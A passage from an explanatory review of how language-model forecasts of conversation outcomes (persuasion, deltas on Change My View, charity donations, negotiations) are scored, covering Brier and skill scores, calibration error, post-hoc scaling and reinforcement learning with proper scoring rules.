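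The Brier score alone doesn't show which remedy a forecaster needs. Someone who sorted the discussions as B does but gave forecasts of 87% and 2% would score 0.209, almost the same as A. For this reason, Freeborn and colleagues don't judge calibration from their overall scores. The score can also fail to show the direction of the errors. In Hoessly's simulations, adding ten percentage points to every forecast produced the same typical Brier score as randomly adding or subtracting ten points, although only the first change made the forecasts consistently too high.

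### The skill score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. If 10% of discussions succeed, always giving 10% scores 0.09. If half succeed, always giving 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.15 would be worse than the base rate in the first collection and much better than it in the second. The Brier skill score deals with this by comparing the forecaster with a reference forecast:

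BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref.

B's skill is 1 − 0.171/0.210 ≈ 0.18, an improvement of 18% over always giving the base rate. When the reference is the base rate of the test set itself, BS_ref equals the uncertainty term, and the formula becomes

BSS = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty.

Skill is positive only when a forecaster gains more by telling discussions apart than it loses through miscalibration. Sicilia and colleagues compare skill to R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. A poor reference forecast raises the skill score without any improvement in the forecasts being scored.

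The skill score also lets a forecaster avoid taking a position. If a discussion gives no useful clues, the forecaster can give the base rate and score no worse than the reference. Under accuracy scoring, the same answer counts as a definite no.

A perfect skill score of 1 would require forecasts of 0% or 100% that were always right. Even a forecaster who knew the true chance of every outcome would reach it only if every outcome were certain. When Hoessly simulated such forecasters with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, their typical Brier score was 0.167, against about 0.25 for the base rate, which is a skill of about 0.33. When the true chances clustered around 50%, knowing them improved the Brier score by only about 0.022, a skill of roughly 0.09. If the early turns of a discussion contain little information about how it will end, a low skill score such as 0.18 may be close to the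 best possible.

Chance also affects the scores. In Hoessly's simulations with evenly spread true probabilities and 300 cases, a perfect forecaster's Brier score fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs. Comparing forecasters on the same discussions removes only some of this variation. B's lead over A is 0.039, with a standard error of about 0.018, so the lead could easily be half as large in a second sample of 100 discussions.

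### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting each forecast on the horizontal axis against the proportion of those discussions that succeeded on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration. B has two points on or almost on the diagonal, at 17% and 60%. C's point at 95% is well below it because fewer of those discussions succeeded than C forecast, and its point at 2% is above it because more did. A has a single point, on the diagonal. The diagram alone could make A look as good as B, so researchers often add a histogram showing how many discussions received each forecast.

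Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the diagram in one number. The researcher divides the forecasts into ranges called bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |ō_k − p̄_k|,

where p̄_k is the average forecast in bin k. With B's and C's two groups in separate bins, A has an ECE of 0, B of 0.001 and C of 0.211. C's forecasts, in other words, are about 21 percentage points off on average.

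A has the lowest ECE because ECE doesn't measure resolution. *JUCAL* (2026) describes an easy way to exploit this, which is to replace a model's confidence in each answer with its overall average accuracy. This brings the ECE to zero but discards all information about which answers are doubtful. Sicilia and colleagues call calibration error an improper choice of score for the same reason.

A low Brier score does not guarantee good calibration either. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) includes a comparison of languages in which Meta's Llama 3 had its highest ECE in Chinese, about 42 percentage points, but nearly its lowest Brier score among the non-English languages, 0.196. An ECE of 42 points adds at least 0.42², or about 0.176, to the Brier score, so miscalibration accounted for almost the whole score. The rest was small because the model's answers were mostly wrong, which made it easy to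 predict whether an answer was right.

ECE also depends on the bins. If all of C's forecasts went into one bin, the ECE would drop from 0.211 to 0.001, because C's average forecast is 29.9% and 30% of the discussions succeed. The overestimates in one group cancel the underestimates in the other. Statistical bias doesn't reveal C's errors either, because it compares only the average forecast with the success rate. Ordinary bins are narrower, but errors can still cancel within each of them on a smaller scale.

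Dimitriadis and colleagues show that changing the number of bins from 9 to 10 or 11 drastically altered the reliability diagram for 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. They instead derive the bins from the data. They sort the forecasts and merge neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecasts has the lower success rate, until the success rate never falls as the forecast rises. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results might stray by chance.

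Language models complicate binning because they tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to exam questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, which leaves many bins nearly empty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. These figures concern a model's confidence in its own answers, but the same tendency would cause the same difficulty in forecasts about someone else's conversation. A scale from 1 to 10 partly avoids it, because each rating can form its own group and the researcher doesn't have to choose bins.

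Developers rarely publish figures that would help someone choose a forecaster. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any such results would probably concern factual questions, and calibration on those may not carry over to forecasts of persuasion.

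### When someone has to act

The best decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on the probability. Suppose a researcher wants to interview people who change their minds and has to invite them while the discussion is still going on. An unnecessary invitation wastes 1 unit of effort, and missing someone who changes their mind is as bad as wasting 9. If the chance of a delta is p, inviting the poster has an expected loss of 1 − p, and not inviting them has an expected loss of 9p. The researcher should therefore send the invitation whenever p is above 10%.

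With A's or B's forecasts, the researcher would invite all 100 posters, and the 70 unnecessary invitations would cost 70. With C's, the researcher would invite only 30 posters, 12 of them unnecessarily, and would miss 12 people who changed their minds, for a total cost of 12 + 108 = 120. C's forecast of 2% would lead the researcher to leave out a group that was well worth inviting.

If each mistake of either kind counts as 1, the right threshold is 50% and the total is the number of wrong predictions, which is 30 for A and 24 for B and C. Accuracy is therefore a suitable measure when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but in most practical uses they aren't. A moderator may prefer ten unnecessary checks to one missed attack, while someone with little time may want to join only the most promising discussions.

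Flores and colleagues show that for a calibrated forecaster the best threshold is always determined by how bad one mistake is relative to the other, as it is here. They also interpret the Brier score as the average loss from acting on the forecasts, apart from a constant factor, over all possible thresholds weighted equally. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, where one mistake is far worse than the other. Someone who knows that only thresholds between, say, 5% and 20% are realistic can average over that range instead.

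In some cases only the order of the forecasts matters. If the researcher has time for 30 interviews and invites the posters with the highest forecasts, B and C lead to the same 30 invitations, so AUC or the success rate among the 30 would be a reasonable measure. But a forecaster chosen by either measure may do badly if someone later applies a fixed threshold to its probabilities.

### Separate scores for early and late cuts

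Test items with different cut points can have very different base rates, and combining them can make a forecaster look more skilled than it is. Suppose the researcher cut 50 of the 100 discussions at turn 3 and the other 50 at turn 10, and 22 posters changed their minds in the first group but only 8 in the second. A program that used only the number of turns, and none of the text, could forecast 44% for the first group and 16% for the second. Its Brier score over all 100 discussions would be 0.190 and its skill +0.09, half of B's, but its skill within each group would be zero.

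*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes the same effect in weather forecasting. Its example is two islands with different climates, where the best possible forecast is each island's usual weather. Nobody has any skill at predicting the weather from day to day, but the combined skill score is positive because the reference forecast uses the average of the two climates, which fits neither island. The score rises as the climates become more different. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each group separately, with its own base rate as the reference. If a single figure is necessary, one option is to average the groups' skill scores, weighted by group size.

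A forecaster can still legitimately use the number of turns, which brings its forecast closer to the true chance given the visible turns. But a study of whether language models understand arguments should not give them credit for counting turns, especially when the random cuts create part of the relation between turns and success.

Combining results from different cut points can also hide poor calibration at one of them. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy, before and after a user tried to talk them out of those answers. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answering trivia questions, the ECE was 6.4 percentage points at the first turn and 26.4 at the second. The combined ECE was 9.4, far below the second-turn figure. A conversation forecaster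 could likewise be well calibrated after ten turns and far too confident after two, when a warning would be most useful.

Scoring each cut point separately requires enough conversations at each one. The Supreme Court arguments in Sicilia and colleagues' test are so long that a typical cut point has only two or three conversations. Researchers can group neighbouring cut points into bands, such as turns 2 to 4 and turns 5 to 9, and report the number of conversations, base rate, calibration and skill for each band. Scoring every long conversation at several cut points would produce more forecasts, but forecasts for the same conversation share an outcome, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than one forecast for each of ten conversations.

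## Tests on eight collections of finished conversations

Sicilia and colleagues used these scores to test GPT-4, Llama 2 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two small models trained in the style of Zephyr, which learned partly from the output of larger models. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The experiments remain useful because they compare three ways of improving a forecast: putting the base rate in the prompt, adjusting the forecasts afterwards, and training the model on conversations with known outcomes.

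### Eight kinds of conversation

| Conversations | Outcome to forecast | Speakers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes between Wikipedia editors | Personal attack | Several | 6.2 |
| Reddit discussions | Personal attack | Several | 5.3 |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | Article deleted | Several | 8.6 |
| Craigslist sales | Buyer gets the best deal | Two | 9.8 |
| Dividing camping supplies | Both sides happy | Two | 11.4 |
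| Dividing a set of items | Deal reached | Two | 5.0 |
| Appeals for charity | Donation made | Two | 20.6 |
| Supreme Court arguments | Petitioner wins | Several | 218 |

The Reddit discussions come from Change My View, but the models had to forecast a personal attack rather than a delta. The charity task is the closest of the eight to persuasion. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) describes this collection as 1,017 dialogues between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One worker tries to persuade the other to give part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. The outcome is a payment, which researchers can observe directly, but it doesn't necessarily show a change of mind, since people may give out of politeness or because they already supported the charity.

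Sicilia and colleagues print the first eleven turns of one such dialogue. The target vaguely remembers the charity from a grocery store, asks whether it is a non-profit, and expresses shock at figures about children in Syria. In the eleventh turn, the persuader asks how much the target would like to give, from nothing to the whole payment. A forecaster stopping there has seen goodwill but no commitment, though the next turn might contain the answer. The dialogues average about 21 turns, so a random cut will often fall after such a request, and the model's input may then already include a pledge. This is the same kind of leak as a delta before the cut, although a pledge is weaker evidence because people can go back on it.

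The persuader's side of these dialogues may not help a forecaster much. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* recounts an earlier analysis of 252 of the dialogues, which found that only one of ten persuasion strategies had a statistically significant association with donating. That analysis did not correct for testing ten strategies. If no strategy were associated with donating and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 40%.

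Sicilia and colleagues average their results over collections, so they give no separate score for the charity dialogues.

### Familiar and unfamiliar collections

The researchers tested on up to 550 conversations from each collection. They set aside another 250 from each for validation and used these to estimate the base rate and fit the later adjustments.

They also tested whether training on some kinds of conversation would help with others. They repeated the training three times, holding out different whole collections each time, so that every collection was held out exactly once.

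| Difficulty | Collections held out of training |
|---|---|
| Easy | Wikipedia disputes, dividing items |
| Medium | Craigslist sales, Wikipedia deletion debates, dividing camping supplies |
| Hard | Supreme Court arguments, appeals for charity, Reddit discussions |

The hard group was meant to have the least in common with the training data. Sicilia and colleagues list no training collection with the same outcome as any of its three members. This looks like a mistake for Reddit, because the training data for the hard group included the Wikipedia disputes, where the outcome is also a personal attack. The charity and court outcomes were new to the model.

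### GPT-4 and Llama 2 without extra training

The researchers multiplied their Brier scores by 100, so a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 25. Lower is still better.

| Help given to the forecaster | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B, direct | Llama 2 70B, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Wrong base rate in the prompt | 22.7 | 23.6 | 66.1 |
| Right base rate in the prompt | 21.8 | 22.0 | 66.1 |
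| Scaling only | 21.1 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Right base rate and scaling | 20.7 | 22.1 | 23.1 |

A forecaster who read none of the conversations and always gave the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in that collection, would have a Brier score of about 22.6. This figure comes from dividing each Brier score by one minus the corresponding skill score. Without help, both models, including GPT-4, did worse than this forecaster.

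With the correct base rate in the prompt, GPT-4 reached a skill of 3.8%, and scaling raised this to 8.5%. Llama 2's direct forecasts reached at most 2.7%. With at most 4,400 test conversations, chance could plausibly shift a comparison between two forecasters by a few tenths of a point, so the difference between Llama 2's 22.0 and 22.1 is meaningless. GPT-4's best lead over the base rate was almost two points, which is probably a real difference.

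Stating the base rate and scaling both correct forecasts that are too high or too low on average, so their benefits partly overlap. Stating the base rate improved GPT-4's score by 2.0 points without scaling but by only 0.4 with it. Once the prompt contained the base rate, scaling brought no further gain for Llama 2 but improved GPT-4's score by another 1.1 points. GPT-4 could apparently tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones better than its stated percentages suggested. It also underestimated the probability of unpleasant outcomes, such as personal attacks.

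Llama 2's unscaled implicit forecasts, read from its internal score for "yes", were far worse than giving 50% every time. Their Brier score was 66.1 whatever base rate the prompt contained. The most likely explanation is that the model gave "yes" almost no probability in any conversation, perhaps because it tended to begin its answers with some other word. A forecaster who always gives 0% is wrong by the full amount whenever the outcome happens, so its Brier score on this scale equals the base rate in percent. That would explain why the score was so high and why it did not change with the base rate in the prompt. It also fits the average error that Sicilia and colleagues report for these forecasts, which were about 49 percentage points too low.

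Scaling fixed most of the problem, but the implicit forecasts were still slightly worse than the base rate. Once their general level was right, they contained little or no useful information about individual conversations.

### How a wrong base rate raised the skill score

GPT-4's skill score was 9.0% when the prompt contained a wrong base rate and 3.8% when it contained the right one. But its forecasts were better with the right base rate, with a Brier score of 21.8 rather than 22.7 (lower is better). The skill score was higher with the wrong base rate because the researchers compared each model with a forecast that always gave the base rate in the prompt, even when that rate was wrong.

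They chose wrong base rates both above and below the 95% confidence interval that a sample of 50 conversations would give. If the true rate is 56%, this interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so a wrong value might be 40% or 72%. They intended these values to be at least as bad as an ordinary person's guess.

Forecasting c when the true rate is ō adds (c − ō)² to the Brier score. The published figures imply a reference score of about 24.9 with the wrong base rates, 2.3 points above 22.6. This difference is 0.023 on the 0 to 1 scale, and its square root is about 0.15, so the wrong base rates were typically off by about 15 percentage points.

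| Base rate in GPT-4's prompt | GPT-4's score | Reference score | Reported skill | Skill against the right base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 21.8 | 22.6 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Wrong | 22.7 | 24.9 | 9.0% | About 0 |

The reference scores are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over collections. Llama 2's direct forecasts imply almost the same two reference scores. The skill of those forecasts also rose, from 2.7% to 5.0%, even though their Brier score got worse.

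Both ways of measuring skill can be useful. The 9.0% shows that reading the conversation helped GPT-4 overcome a bad starting point, but only enough to match the score it would have got by predicting the right base rate without reading anything. Someone choosing between prompts should compare Brier scores, or calculate every skill score against the same reference.

Sicilia and colleagues say large models improve on prior knowledge by up to 9%. GPT-4's 8.5% improvement with the right base rate and scaling is the better support for this claim, because the reference in that comparison was a sensible forecast.

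Even a poor guess at the base rate helped GPT-4, which scored 22.7 with one and 23.8 without (lower is better). This matters for a new forum, where nobody yet knows how often people change their minds. Reminders without numbers, for example that every outcome has some chance of happening, did worse overall.

### Adjusting forecasts afterwards

For post-hoc scaling, Sicilia and colleagues wanted a formula that would work for percentages written in an answer as well as for implicit forecasts. It has three steps:

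z = log(p / (1 − p))

z′ = z/τ − β

p_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−z′)).

The first step turns the forecast p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The second adjusts the log-odds, and the third turns the result back into a probability. A τ above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and a τ between 0 and 1 moves them away from 50%. A positive β lowers every forecast.

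With τ = 2 and β = 0.4, a forecast of 0.80 becomes about 0.57. The odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4, so z is about 1.39. Dividing by τ gives 0.69, and subtracting β leaves 0.29, which converts back to a forecast of about 0.57. The same parameters change 0.50 to 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.25. The first forecast was too extreme and too high, so both parameters lowered it. The last forecast rose because τ raised it towards 50% by more than β lowered it.

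For forecaster C in the invented example of 100 Change My View discussions, τ ≈ 3.45 and β ≈ 0.45 turn the forecasts of 95% and 2% into 60% and 17%. The forecasts stay in the same order as long as τ is positive.

The researchers used about 250 conversations with known outcomes to choose the parameters. They fitted both parameters by logistic regression, which minimises the log score, and also tried versions with β fixed at zero. They kept whichever version had the lowest Brier score on the validation data. Two alternative formulas from earlier research on factual questions beat theirs in at most a fifth of comparisons, and in those cases by only 0.03 points on average.

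The main drawback is that forecasting a new kind of conversation requires a labelled sample, so a researcher must first wait for a few hundred such conversations to finish. Even then the forecasts may not be worth using, since Freeborn and colleagues' scaled forecasts on Change My View still had negative skill.

### Training models to give better probabilities

Training changes the model itself, so it can teach the model which features of a conversation matter. Sicilia and colleagues used one method for implicit forecasts and another for direct ones.

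For implicit forecasts they used ordinary supervised training, in which a model sees many examples with the correct answers. Training raises the probability of "yes" if the outcome happened and of "no" if it didn't, which improves the log score in both cases. Although each example pushes the forecast towards 0% or 100%, the log score is strictly proper, so the model can still learn probabilities in between. If ten conversations have openings too similar for the model to tell apart, and seven end in a deal, the model does best by giving all ten 70%.

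This method doesn't work for direct forecasts, because small changes in the model don't change a written number smoothly. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's answers a reward and makes answers with better rewards more likely. Their reward was the log score with its sign reversed, so an answer of "72%" gets −0.33 if the outcome happens and −1.27 if it doesn't.

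In most reinforcement learning of this kind, the model learns from its own answers. Here it learned from answers that another procedure had produced, with a correction for how likely the model itself would have been to write them. The researchers compared three procedures:

- The Explorer gave random probabilities centred on the average outcome in the training data.
- The Exploiter copied the forecasts of a model that had already had supervised training.
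- The Quantizer sorted the training conversations into clusters, usually ten per collection, using the model's internal representation of the text. It then gave each conversation the average outcome of its cluster.

The Quantizer worked best overall. The Exploiter did worst on unfamiliar collections, presumably because its forecasts fitted the training data too closely. When the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on the Quantizer's answers, the improvement was smaller and less consistent.

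### What happened on unfamiliar conversations

The best model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with supervised training on about four times the standard amount of data. On new conversations from collections used in its training, its Brier score was about 11% better than that of the 70-billion-parameter version without this supervised training. With the standard amount of data, the improvement was about 5%.

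| Test of the 7B model | Implicit forecasts | Compared with 70B | Direct forecasts | Compared with 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections, right base rate and scaling | 19.6 | 11.4% better | 22.8 | 3.2% worse |
| Unfamiliar collections, right base rate and scaling | 21.4 | 3.7% better | 22.8 | 3.4% worse |
| Unfamiliar collections, wrong base rate, no scaling | 23.3 | 0.7% better | 23.6 | 2.3% worse |

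Both sets of results in the table come from models trained on the larger amount of data, and the direct forecasts come from the Quantizer method. The score of 19.6 is about 13% better than 22.6, the score for always giving the base rate, and it is also better than GPT-4's best score of 20.7. Comparing it only with the 70B model could be misleading, because that model barely improved on the base rate. On familiar kinds of conversation, training on a few thousand labelled examples improved forecasts more than using a much larger model did.

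Much of this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar collections. Given the right base rate and scaling, the trained model still had a skill of about 5%. With a wrong base rate and no scaling, it scored 23.3, worse than both always giving the right base rate and GPT-4's 22.7 under the same conditions.

Results also varied widely between the groups of collections behind this average. In the test without scaling, the implicit forecasts were 8.9% better than the 70B model on the easy group and 2.9% better on the medium group, but 6.9% worse on the hard group, which includes the charity dialogues. The direct forecasts were 10.7% worse on the easy group and 3.7% worse on the medium group, but 4.5% better on the hard group.

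Sicilia and colleagues suggest that direct training may preserve abilities the model already had, which would help it with new kinds of conversation. Another possible explanation is that the directly trained forecasts varied little. For Llama 2 7B, their standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the implicit forecasts. Forecasts that stay close to one number avoid large errors when the model's knowledge doesn't transfer, but they can't do much better than the base rate. Even on familiar collections, the direct forecasts scored 22.8, which means they had no skill after reinforcement learning.

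The method's results also depended on the model. Supervised training made the 7B Zephyr model worse on unfamiliar collections, widening its gap with the 70B model from 9.1% to 13%. A 1B model came within 0.5% of the 70B model on familiar collections but was 10% behind on unfamiliar ones.

### Later work on scores as rewards

Since 2024, researchers have had better results from reinforcement learning on direct forecasts, though mostly for news events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and tested it on another 965. The model could read only news published before a cutoff date, much as a conversation forecaster can read only the turns before the cut.

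For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made an answer more likely if it scored better than the average of the eight. Suppose there were only three answers, with forecasts of 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. Using the Brier score with its sign reversed, their rewards would be −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of about −0.19, so the first would become less likely and the other two more likely. When a similar event doesn't happen, high forecasts become less likely instead. Some versions of this method also divide the rewards by their spread within the group, but Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it would distort the incentive to give the true probability.

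The tests compared five strictly proper scores as rewards. On the 0 to 1 scale, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186. Training with the Brier score reduced this to 0.165, and training with the log score gave almost the same result. The event happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting that rate would have scored 0.204. Relative to that baseline, training raised the model's skill from about 9% to about 19%.

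The choice of score made more difference to calibration. The expected calibration error fell from 11.0 percentage points to 5.7 with the Brier score and 4.3 with the log score, but only to 9.5 with a score that gives most weight to errors around 50%. Most of these comparisons used a single training run for each score, so the small differences may be due to chance. In theory, all five scores reward honesty equally, but they differ in which mistakes they penalise most, which can matter when a model learns from a limited number of examples.

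*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also uses the Brier score, combining it with a reward for correct answers so that a model learns both to solve problems and to state how confident it is in its solutions. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the score to train agents that search for information and update their forecasts of an event over time. Such an agent can improve by finding better evidence or by drawing better conclusions from it. A model that sees only part of a conversation has nothing to search for, so it can improve only by drawing better conclusions from what it sees.

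These results make it doubtful that the weak direct forecasts of 2024 reflect a limit of reinforcement learning. But the newer methods may not work as well on conversations, because news questions come with articles that may point strongly towards one answer, whereas the early turns of a conversation may contain little evidence of how it will end.

Scaling the forecasts of the untrained GPT-OSS-120B, which takes less computing than training, might have achieved a good part of the gain. The untrained model was poorly calibrated, and its average calibration error of 11 percentage points contributes at least about 0.012 to its Brier score, more than half of the 0.021 that training removed. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for a direct comparison of training and external adjustment, with the same model, data and computing budget.

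In Sicilia and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B with scaling and the right base rate but no training scored 22.7 over the eight collections, about the same as always forecasting the base rate. The trained version, also with scaling, scored 19.6 on familiar collections. Scaling alone couldn't have produced this gain, because the model had to learn to tell conversations apart. The comparison is unequal, though, because scaling used about 250 labelled conversations per collection and training used thousands.

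Researchers have tested newer models on some of the same conversations, but with different questions. Tran and colleagues tested models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 on a larger set of Change My View discussions, some of which ended in a personal attack. Only generative language models exceeded 70% accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how good their probabilities were. For the charity dialogues, *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model must say how many dollars the target gave without seeing anything the target wrote. The prompt includes the usual donation, around 2 dollars. As with a stated base rate, the model can give that figure as a safe answer without reading the dialogue. The reply also contains no probability to score.

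## The test on Change My View discussions

The charity dialogues were the closest of those eight collections to persuasion, but even they recorded a donation rather than a change of mind. In May 2026, Freeborn and colleagues applied the same protocol to Change My View with a delta as the outcome, and they revised the paper that November. Their interest was partly philosophical, because some theories of rational belief predict that people who share evidence should end up agreeing, but in practice they often don't. Their companion paper for a philosophy of science conference gives the example of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, who testified to a US Senate committee in September 2018. Before the hearing, 42% of people polled were unsure which of them to believe. Days after it, only 22% were unsure, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

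The researchers wanted to know which ways of arguing go with a change of mind. As a baseline, they had a language model estimate from the text alone how likely persuasion was. They then tested whether information about argumentative strategies added anything to that estimate.

### Forecasts before and after scaling

The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 rated each partial conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers scored the resulting probabilities before and after post-hoc scaling.

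| Forecaster | Brier score | F1 | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.282 | 0.637 | −0.222 |
| Llama 8B, scaled | 0.236 | 0.765 | −0.022 |
| Llama 70B | 0.312 | 0.555 | −0.350 |
| Llama 70B, scaled | 0.238 | 0.776 | −0.030 |

All four skill scores are negative, so both models did worse than the reference forecast, though only slightly after scaling. Before scaling, they also did worse than a forecast of 50% for every discussion, which always scores 0.25.

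The larger model performed worse than the smaller one before scaling, and almost equally well after it. Scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the 70B model's F1 rose from 0.555 to 0.776 because a different share of its forecasts ended up above 50%, not because it got better at telling persuadable posters from stubborn ones.

The companion paper reports rounded Brier scores and F1 for the 70B model but omits the skill scores. Someone who read only that paper would see two large improvements but could not tell that the improved forecasts were still worse than the reference.

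### What the scores reveal about the sample

The papers don't state how many of the test discussions ended in a delta, but the scores allow an estimate. Rearranging the formula for skill gives the Brier score of the reference forecast:

BS_ref = BS / (1 − BSS) = 0.312 / 1.350 ≈ 0.231.

The other three rows of the table give the same figure. If the reference was a constant forecast equal to the base rate ō of the test set, then ō(1 − ō) = 0.231, so ō is about 36% or 64%.

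F1 helps to choose between them. A forecaster who answers "yes" to every discussion finds all the successes and raises a false alarm for every failure, so

F1 = 2ō / (1 + ō).

If the base rate is 64%, answering "yes" for every discussion gives an F1 of about 0.78, very close to the scaled models' 0.765 and 0.776. If the base rate is 36%, it gives only about 0.53, and a model would have to classify at least 79% of discussions correctly to reach 0.776. Such a model could also get a Brier score of about 0.14 or lower by giving one probability to the discussions it marked "yes" and another to the rest. Forecasts with that much information would be unlikely to score 0.238 after scaling. The base rate was therefore probably about 64%, and the scaled models were probably answering "yes" to nearly everything.

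This inference assumes that the reference was a constant base rate and that F1 treats a delta as the positive class, as is usual. If the reference rate came from a different sample, it would have fitted the test set slightly less well, and the true base rate would be somewhat further from 50%.

The low F1 before scaling is also consistent with a model that could barely distinguish successful discussions from unsuccessful ones. Suppose 64 of 100 discussions succeed and a model predicts success for 44, of which 30 do succeed. Its F1 is 60/108, or 0.56. Picking 44 discussions at random would yield about 28 successes on average. Other combinations give the same F1, but this one shows how a model can move from 0.56 to 0.78 just by predicting success more often.

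A base rate of 64% would be about twice what Tan and colleagues found in reasonably active discussions. It would also be well above the estimated rate for the whole forum. Nabhani and colleagues count 11,643 deltas for 20,436 posts, and posters who award any give 1.5 on average, so roughly 38% of posts would have at least one. Freeborn and colleagues describe their 3,051 posts as Tan and colleagues' corpus, but that corpus is several times larger, and they don't explain how they obtained the smaller set.

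The 3,051 discussions may come from the posts behind Tan and colleagues' 4,263 pairs of winning and losing arguments. The discussions behind those pairs had at least ten challengers each, which would explain why the 3,051 are so busy. But they also each contain a delta, so the base rate would be 100% for whole discussions and 50% for the paired arguments, and neither is close to 64%. Without knowing what counted as one test item and what counted as a success, it is difficult to say which live discussions these results apply to.

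Scaling parameters fitted to data in which 64% of discussions succeed would make forecasts far too high if reused on data in which 30% do. Forecasting 64% for every discussion in the second set would add 0.34², or about 0.116, to the Brier score compared with forecasting 30%.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much more capable models are now available. Its failure to beat the base rate is weak evidence of how well they could forecast from the same discussions, but it does show that the baseline for the second half of the study was weak.

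### Ten argumentative strategies

For the second half, a separate language-model pipeline described in short phrases what each reply was doing. Clustering and a review by the researchers reduced the roughly 1,700 different phrases to ten strategies, such as conceding a point or changing the subject. Each reply then received a label for each strategy, 1 if it used the strategy and 0 if it didn't. A list of strategies that the researchers built from earlier research on social influence gave similar results.

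Three logistic models connect these labels to deltas. A logistic model adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of an outcome. If s is the list of ten labels and p is Llama's forecast, the models are, leaving out the constant term:

- strategies alone: β·s
- strategies added to the forecast: β·s + γp
- strategies interacting with the forecast: β·s + γp + p(δ·s).

The third model lets a strategy's weight rise or fall with the forecast. For example, concession might count for more in a discussion that already looks promising. Freeborn and colleagues report that this model consistently did better than the other two, and they give its coefficients.

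| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concession or compromise | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Empathy | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting boundaries | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Offering alternative perspectives | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Direct challenge to the poster's reasoning | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
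| Deflection | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the strategy had no association with deltas. With ten strategies tested together, a common correction requires a p-value below 0.005. The two positive results and those for challenge and deflection meet this threshold, but the result for logical reasoning does not.

In an ordinary logistic model, a coefficient of +0.86 multiplies the odds of a delta by e^0.86, or about 2.4. That would raise a 30% chance of a delta to about 50%. Empathy would multiply the odds by about 1.5, challenge by 0.69 and deflection by 0.62.

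These conversions may not apply, because a model with interactions has two coefficients for each strategy, one in β and one in δ, and the table lists only one. If +0.86 belongs to β, it is the effect of concession when Llama's forecast is 0%. If it belongs to δ, the interaction has no effect at a forecast of 0% and grows with the forecast, multiplying the odds by about 1.5 at 50%. The signs suggest which strategies are associated with deltas, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain until someone publishes both sets of coefficients.

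Freeborn and colleagues take the better fit of the interaction model as a sign that concession is most predictive when the forecast is moderate, because it can't help in hopeless cases and isn't needed in easy ones. The fit alone can't show this. Even without an interaction, a fixed coefficient of +0.86 raises a 50% chance by 20 percentage points, a 5% chance by 6 and a 95% chance by 3. The interaction term makes the effect on the log-odds rise or fall steadily with the forecast, so it can't produce a peak in the middle on that scale.

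### The missing scores for the strategy models

According to the abstract, adding the strategies "markedly improves predictive power". Neither the revised paper nor its companion gives a Brier score for any of the three logistic models, although the main paper says they will be reported. Readers therefore can't tell how large the improvement is or whether any of the models beat the base rate.

A feature of a discussion can have a very small p-value and still be of little use for forecasting. Suppose challengers concede a point in a fifth of discussions, and the poster awards a delta in 45% of those and 26% of the rest. The odds ratio is about 2.3, close to the published coefficient for concession if we read it in the ordinary way. With thousands of discussions the p-value would be tiny, but a forecaster who made perfect use of this difference would have a skill of only about 3%.

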